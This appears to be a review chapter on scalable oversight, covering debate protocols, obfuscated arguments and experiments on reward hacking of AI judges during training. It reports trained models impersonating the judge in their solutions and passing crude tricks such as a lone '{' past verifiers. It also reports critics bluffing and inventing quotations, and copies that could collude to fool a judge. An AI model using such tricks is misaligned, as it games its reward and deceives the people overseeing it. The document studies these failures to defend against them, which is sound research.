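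### Using questions to find factual errors

Questioning can also expose errors without a debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), an early experiment, one language model questioned another over several turns about a claim the second had made, looking for inconsistent answers. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors. It works when a false claim conflicts with other things the model has learned, but a model that has learned a falsehood along with its consequences could answer every question consistently. The method also used only prompts, so the models had not learned to withstand questioning.

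In a harder test in 2026, Zhang and colleagues told the answering model to defend a wrong answer. The questioning model rejected most of these defences in both versions of the test. This is encouraging, but a model told to deceive may be much worse at it than one that training has rewarded for convincing the questioner.

A judge who questions a persuasive model, as in consultancy, has neither of the advantages that cross-examination gives a debater. The model sees the whole conversation, so it can often work out why the judge is asking and fit its answer to what it has already said. The judge also has to think of the right question, which is hard for someone who doesn't understand the subject. In an experiment with human judges by Michael and others (2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite, many mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In the calculator experiment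 described earlier, a judge was easier to mislead after asking questions than after hearing one argument. The judge could question a fresh copy of the model instead, but would still need someone to suggest what to ask.

### A hundred steps and one error

Cross-examination can force a debater to commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find the error in it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which contain an error that neither side can find.

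Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, separately for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but to know which one, a debater would need to know roughly where the factor is, and there is no publicly known fast method for finding that out.

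The honest debater can only pick a range at random, which gives it a 1% chance of picking the false claim. If the dishonest debater splits that range into another 100, the chance of picking the false claim both times is 1 in 10,000. Equal ability doesn't help, because neither debater knows where the error is, and the judge needs that information.

The judge could try checking more claims. Suppose somebody could settle each of the 100 claims separately, and the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. After 50 randomly chosen claims turn out to be true, the judge should be 67% confident that the argument is sound. To reach 95% confidence, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 claims and find them all true.

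Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They chose it because it is simple. Their more worrying finding was that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

They also describe how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. At least one of these claims must be false, because if both were true, F would be true. In formal logic, exactly one is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the debater never needs to know which one.

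This can happen without trickery. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one would squirt further, and she couldn't find the mistake.

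Rejecting every long argument that neither side can check would also reject honest arguments, which can look the same as dishonest ones. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but need dozens of steps to justify it to a beginner. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. A dishonest opponent can say that one of those claims is probably wrong without being able to say which, and an honest opponent would say the same about a false argument.

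They concluded that a debate can establish an answer only if the argument is small enough that a random search could find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Most theoretical replies since then have used one of these two exceptions.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge. In the version with cross-examination, the opponent checks every step and names one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If a model writes a contract, a person might have to read only a few sentences of it, however long it is.

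They prove that the honest side can always win with not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But the proof assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge any step, and that human judgement is correct by definition. It also doesn't cover arguments that are too long to write out. The claims about ranges of numbers would not count as steps, because no person could judge whether a range with hundreds of digits at each end contains a factor.

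Another theorem allows for judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one, predicting that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of human judgements depends on a constant K, defined so that if each of these probabilities changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount.

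"A constant number of judgements" can still be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, because proofs like this are rarely optimized to keep such numbers small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why a model may be unable to write everything out even when it finds the problem easy. The model's own reasoning may be short, but the version a person could judge may be too long to produce. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

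### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. It no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. One round goes like this:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true.
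3. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The next round examines that claim in the same way, and in the last round human judgement settles it.

The prover earns more the further off the estimate is, but only if it correctly identifies whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the example with 100 claims, the estimator can predict that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each claim a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. (If it treated the claims as independent, 99% for each would imply a 37% chance that all 100 were true.) The prover doesn't know which claim is false, so it will probably pick a true one. The estimate for that claim is only one percentage point too low, so the prover earns almost nothing and the obfuscation doesn't help it.

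The difficulty comes when the prover is honest and all 100 claims are true. A dishonest estimator can give exactly the same estimates, and each is again only one point off. To protect the honest prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its argument to be stable. If the probability that each smaller claim differs from the truth is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most

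ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fairly small number. An argument that fails if any of its 100 claims is false has a ρ of 100, because 1% errors are enough to reverse its conclusion. Suppose instead that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Reversing that claim would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

Under this condition, an honest prover that can answer all the smaller questions is guaranteed a minimum reward on most questions. A dishonest prover gets less on average against a good estimator, even if its argument is unstable and nobody can find the error. The method therefore rejects some true arguments rather than accepting false ones, which is the safer way to fail.

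The guarantee for the estimator has three weaknesses. First, the proof allows the estimator more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, 2³ᵠ is about a billion, so the method needs arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. Second, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and each prover may need a different estimator. Third, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure it uses requires the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, but their paper contains no experiments.

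An earlier version also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found the error and repaired it for the July 2026 version. This kind of theory is new enough that a proof checked in Lean would be welcome, like the one for the main 2023 theorem about varying judgements.

### Choosing at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these weaknesses. The first debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Its opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. The opponent doesn't have to know which claims are false.

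If the original claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1 in ρ chance of selecting a false claim. The table applies this to an argument with one round, and its last column gives the number of repeated debates needed to expose a false claim with 95% probability.

| Argument | ρ | Chance of exposing a false claim in one debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps must be right | 100 | 1% | 299 |
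| Most of 99 papers agree, and supposedly 50 do | 50 | 2% | 149 |
| Most papers agree, and supposedly two thirds do | 4 | 25% | 11 |

The chances multiply across rounds, so three rounds with a ρ of 4 leave a 1 in 64 chance per debate. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question, whatever the dishonest side does.

It doesn't make the 100-step argument any easier, though. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can if the only way to learn whether a step is right is to ask for a judgement on it. To be right 95% of the time about an argument like this, the judge and the honest debater together must check at least 90 steps. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit, but it moves nearly all the checking from the judge to the debater, which is still very useful when human time is scarce.

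The judge may not need a second debater if an argument is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether two models will really have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. They construct interactive proofs with a single model for robust computations, which let the judge check a random sample. Their main method requires the whole computation to be specified in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let the debaters break up the problem as they go. But the result suggests that, for robust arguments, much of the protection comes from the argument's structure rather than from an opponent.

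Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that models could use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument, where a single wrong step invalidates the argument, and debate for parts that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. This might work well for a review of drug trials, but it is less clear that it would work for a security review, where one overlooked bug can make a program unsafe.

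Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with panels of AI judges, this doesn't help if nearly everyone misjudges the same step. Judging even a single step may be harder than the theories assume. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some of the bad arguments, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

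## What happens to a grader's advantage when a model is trained against it

When a grader picks the best of several answers, a short formula gives the value of its accuracy. Suppose the answers' true quality and the grader's scores jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of ρ. If the grader picks the highest-scoring of N answers, its choice beats an average answer by an expected

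ρ × σ × m(N),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the true quality of a model's exam answers has a standard deviation of 10 marks. The table shows how many marks different graders gain by choosing among them.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect grader | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
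|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 | 16.2 |

To prove the formula, Reddy and Karmakar split each answer's quality into a part that the score predicts and a part unrelated to the score. The grader chooses by score alone, so the unrelated part averages zero in the answers it picks. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same formula to compare judges that score different numbers of candidates. In its table, a cheap judge with a correlation of 0.5 that can score 100 answers gains more than an expensive one with a correlation of 0.8 that can score only four.

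A less accurate grader can therefore compensate by choosing from more candidates, but it may need many. To match a perfect grader that chooses from four answers, a grader with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31. If the perfect grader chooses from N answers, the number that a grader with correlation ρ needs approaches N^(1/ρ²) for very large N, which is N⁴ when ρ is 0.5.

Real scores don't always follow a normal distribution, and when they don't, the correlation can be a poor guide. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, a grader with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect grader's result when choosing among 4,096 computer programs. Language models judging real code had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect result when choosing among 32. Selection depends on whether the answers with the highest scores are good, which a correlation over all answers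 can hide.

### Why training can do more damage than selection

In every column of the table, the gain keeps growing with N. It grows more slowly with a poor grader, but more selection never makes the chosen answer worse. In experiments, however, more selection has sometimes made the chosen answer worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early test with GPT-3 models. They treated the scores of a large reward model (a model trained to score answers) as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the true score rose at first and then fell. This happened both when they picked the best of N answers and when they used reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the true gain followed

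d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. They had worked out this formula using N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tried 60,000. As they point out, normally distributed noise in the scores can't cause a fall like this.

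Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the fall with very short programs. When they picked programs by running them, the average true score rose from 0.08 to 0.83 as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. When they used a learned grader that looked only at which operations appeared in a program, and in what order, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, though the grader's own scores for its choices kept rising. In a richer set of programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

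Training also changes which answers the model writes, so the correlation a developer measured beforehand may no longer apply. In the earlier example, where the model learned to write its wrong answers more convincingly, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.14 even though the grader stayed the same.

There is also a limit on how much optimisation a learned grader can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a grader that has learned from M comparisons between answers, and a model that may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. If true quality is normally distributed, they prove that the gain can't exceed

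σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Past a certain point, then, more optimisation can't help unless the grader has more data, and the data requirement grows extremely fast. If 2pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.7 standard deviations. Doubling that limit takes about a billion times as many comparisons.

To test how the gain depends on K and M, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. Their scaling law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. It suggests that, in practice, K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

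### Capability gap or judge accuracy?

There are two competing explanations for how quickly a model learns to exploit a judge. One is that the speed depends on the gap in ability between them, so a judge that is safe with today's model will become unsafe as models improve. The other is that it depends on the judge's own accuracy, so a developer could make a judge safer by improving it, even if the graded model improves just as much.

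Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In their debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. They gave every language model one Elo rating for its skill as a judge and another for its skill as a debater, then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The chance that a judge rated J defeats a debater rated D is

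1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But general ability didn't help equally in the two roles. In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen system's *general* rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's. For a game about hidden backdoors in code, where greater ability helped the attacker much more, they estimate 10.0%.

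The paper's framework is about gaps, but its debate result fits the judge-accuracy account fairly well. If greater general ability barely improves debaters' performance, the judge's ability mostly determines the outcome. However, the debaters hadn't trained against the judges, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have learned from such training.

The two accounts are hard to separate because replacing a judge with a better one both improves accuracy and changes the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate them by varying both the model and the judge, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges came from three companies or institutes and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They saw the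 problem and the solution but no reference answer, and replied "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training, then measured what share of its ability to reject wrong answers it lost. For example, a judge whose rejection rate for wrong answers falls from 80% before training to 20% afterwards has lost three quarters of that ability. The gap between judge and model is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy, so a larger number means the judge has a bigger lead.

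Wang had picked two comparisons in advance in which the judge with the bigger lead was the less accurate one:

| Model | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until half the ability was lost | Average loss, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

The model fooled the judge in the first row 3.5 times sooner than the judge in the second, although the first judge should have lasted at least as long if the gap were what mattered. The ratio depends on the threshold, and it was 2.6 when Wang counted the steps until 30% of the ability was lost. The second comparison, in the last two rows, also went against the gap explanation.

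Across all 12 pairings, more accurate judges tended to lose less, with a correlation of −0.69 between the average loss and the judge's AUC. The correlation between the average loss and the gap was only −0.30, which could easily be chance. Accuracy also seems to depend on more than size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters grading the same 0.5B model, the average loss was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

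Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one problem about how many pictures three children drew altogether, the 1.5B model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. No pairing of model and judge raised the model's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, the smallest OLMo judge accepted practically all of the 0.5B model's answers by the end of training, when only 2% of them were right. When the reward was based on the true answers instead, the same training raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points but didn't detectably improve the 0.5B model, so the judges explain only the larger model's failure to improve.

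This is good evidence against a simple version of the gap account, but it isn't decisive. Twelve pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. With only two graded models, the gap is also just a transformed version of the judge's AUC with a different constant subtracted for each model. Most importantly, the experiment provides little evidence about the case that worries people most, a judge clearly weaker than the model it grades. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model, and the one smaller judge, which showed no sign of a gap effect, could solve about as many problems as the model it graded.

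In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied the size of the graded model. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest true score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the difference between learned and true scores was about the same for both.

### Which loopholes a model finds

A more accurate judge isn't always safer to train against, though. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a judge specially trained to check maths answers was very accurate on fixed sets of answers, but during reinforcement learning the graded model learned to exploit it and training collapsed. The same judge without the special training didn't have this problem.

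Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A model can only learn a trick if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge accepts it. They define a trick's exposure as

(number of answers per training step) × (share that use the trick) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

Suppose the model produces 256 answers at each training step. If 4% of them use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the trick earns about six rewards per step. If only 0.3% use a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, that trick earns fewer than one on average. The model will probably learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

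The judges had the reference answer but still often accepted crude tricks, such as a response containing only an opening brace, "{", or only the words "Thought process:". The specially trained maths judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its original version. Yet it was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, so a standard accuracy test would have favoured the judge that was easier to fool this way.

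Small models almost never use these tricks on their own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained model resembled any of the 14 types, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained the tricks at different rates. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited the judge in 12. In all 12, it first learned the trick with the highest exposure. Predicting the trick that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six of those runs, and predicting the one that the model used most often would have been right in two.

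In the main runs, these examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would include by accident. But the prediction was also right in six further runs that each used only two tricks, which appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the data. When the researchers blocked one trick and predicted which would replace it, they were right in three of four runs.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. This follows from how the training loop adjusts rewards within a group of answers. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula, a trick that earns the only reward in a group of eight gets an adjusted reward of +2.47, but only +0.54 if five honest answers also pass. So a judge is most at risk of being exploited when the model can't yet do the task, because few honest answers earn a reward.

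In some runs, the model later switched from its first trick to another that the judge accepted more often. Lyu and colleagues also searched only for known tricks in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model may find others. This is one way a capability gap could still matter, since a better writer may produce more kinds of convincing wrong answers and so be more likely to find one that the judge accepts. We can't predict how the judge would respond to those answers from its accuracy on today's.

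### Adding a critic during training

If the graded model keeps finding new ways to fool a fixed judge, the judge may need help that changes along with the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward.

The graded model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style maths problems by itself. The graded model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker of the two for most of training.

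In the version with a critic, each round went like this:

1. The model writes a solution, with its private reasoning hidden from the judge.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

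Training improves the model in both roles. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results and did not show them to the judge or the model.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7%. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

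With a critic, accuracy peaked only two percentage points higher, but it stayed near that peak instead of falling. The stability is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

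The solver trained without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

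Such tricks are also easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained with true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the solver trained against the judge lost much less of its reward. They suggest that the same weakness in the judge can often be exploited on every question, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few.

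The comparison calls for caution. The results without a critic combine three runs and the results with a critic combine four, although settings differed between runs, and only one run used true answers. The researchers also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are. The debate runs had a learning rate four times lower, and only half of their training examples were solutions, so slower training could explain some of the delay in exploitation.

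### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly ever solve the problems itself. The solver exploited this judge faster, as both the gap account and the judge-accuracy account predict.

A critique helped the weak judge, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With the reply, solver accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and one critique. The reply made no difference when the normal judge was grading. This fits the idea that a judge needs more help the less it can work out by itself. However, the critic often bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters when facing the weak judge, and the solver's reply also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

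By the end of training, instructions made little difference to how the models behaved. The critic's standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything, because conceding reduced its reward. The same pressure could also improve behavior. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but with training it came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before.

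### Critics that exploit the judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a dishonest critic is acceptable. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. Developers would discard the critiques after training and keep only the solver, so a lying critic does no direct harm as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

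Training breaks down when the critic lies too successfully. In early runs, its messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. A correct solution then earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has little to learn from. The critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to anticipate every possible objection.

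Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, although the critic became more aggressive at 150. But some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit also restricts what an honest critic could tell the judge. They think players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

Wells and others (2026) found this kind of exploitation in concurrent work that also trained debaters on maths with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that work could already solve most of the easier problems it trained on, and think this led the researchers to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. The word limits may explain part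 of the difference in results, since Kenton's own critic caused a similar problem without them.

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding the critic for telling the truth, using an answer key and keeping the solver unchanged. In one, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So the critic learned to identify wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked, or the critic's arguments may have rarely changed them.

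Debate is limited as a source of advantage because the reward depends on how a weaker judge responds to the critic. This is true even when the critic is as capable as the solver and knows exactly where the mistake is.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 pieces of text per problem. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers simulated training each role separately by choosing the solutions, critiques or replies that did best with the judge.

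The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's ratings but lowered the solutions' accuracy. Adding a critique corrected this. Adding replies helped further on programming and puzzles but did harm on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think for longer also worked better than debate.

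Choosing the most effective critiques, however, made no measurable difference. An ordinary critique from an untrained critic was enough. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver after their preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs without a critic.

Both results could be right. Gould and others could choose only among solutions that Sonnet 4.6 already writes, and an ordinary critic may be able to handle nearly all of those. Their critics also had no private reasoning, and they tested too few problems to rule out a small benefit. In reinforcement learning, the solver can gradually develop solutions that it would never have written at the start, including ones that get past a particular critic. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form a more elaborate fixed grader, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect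 that a solver trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. If they are right, the critic has to keep improving to preserve the judge's advantage. The solver and critic must also both be trying to win, because two cooperating copies of a model could agree to fool the judge, and neither would have a reason to reveal it.
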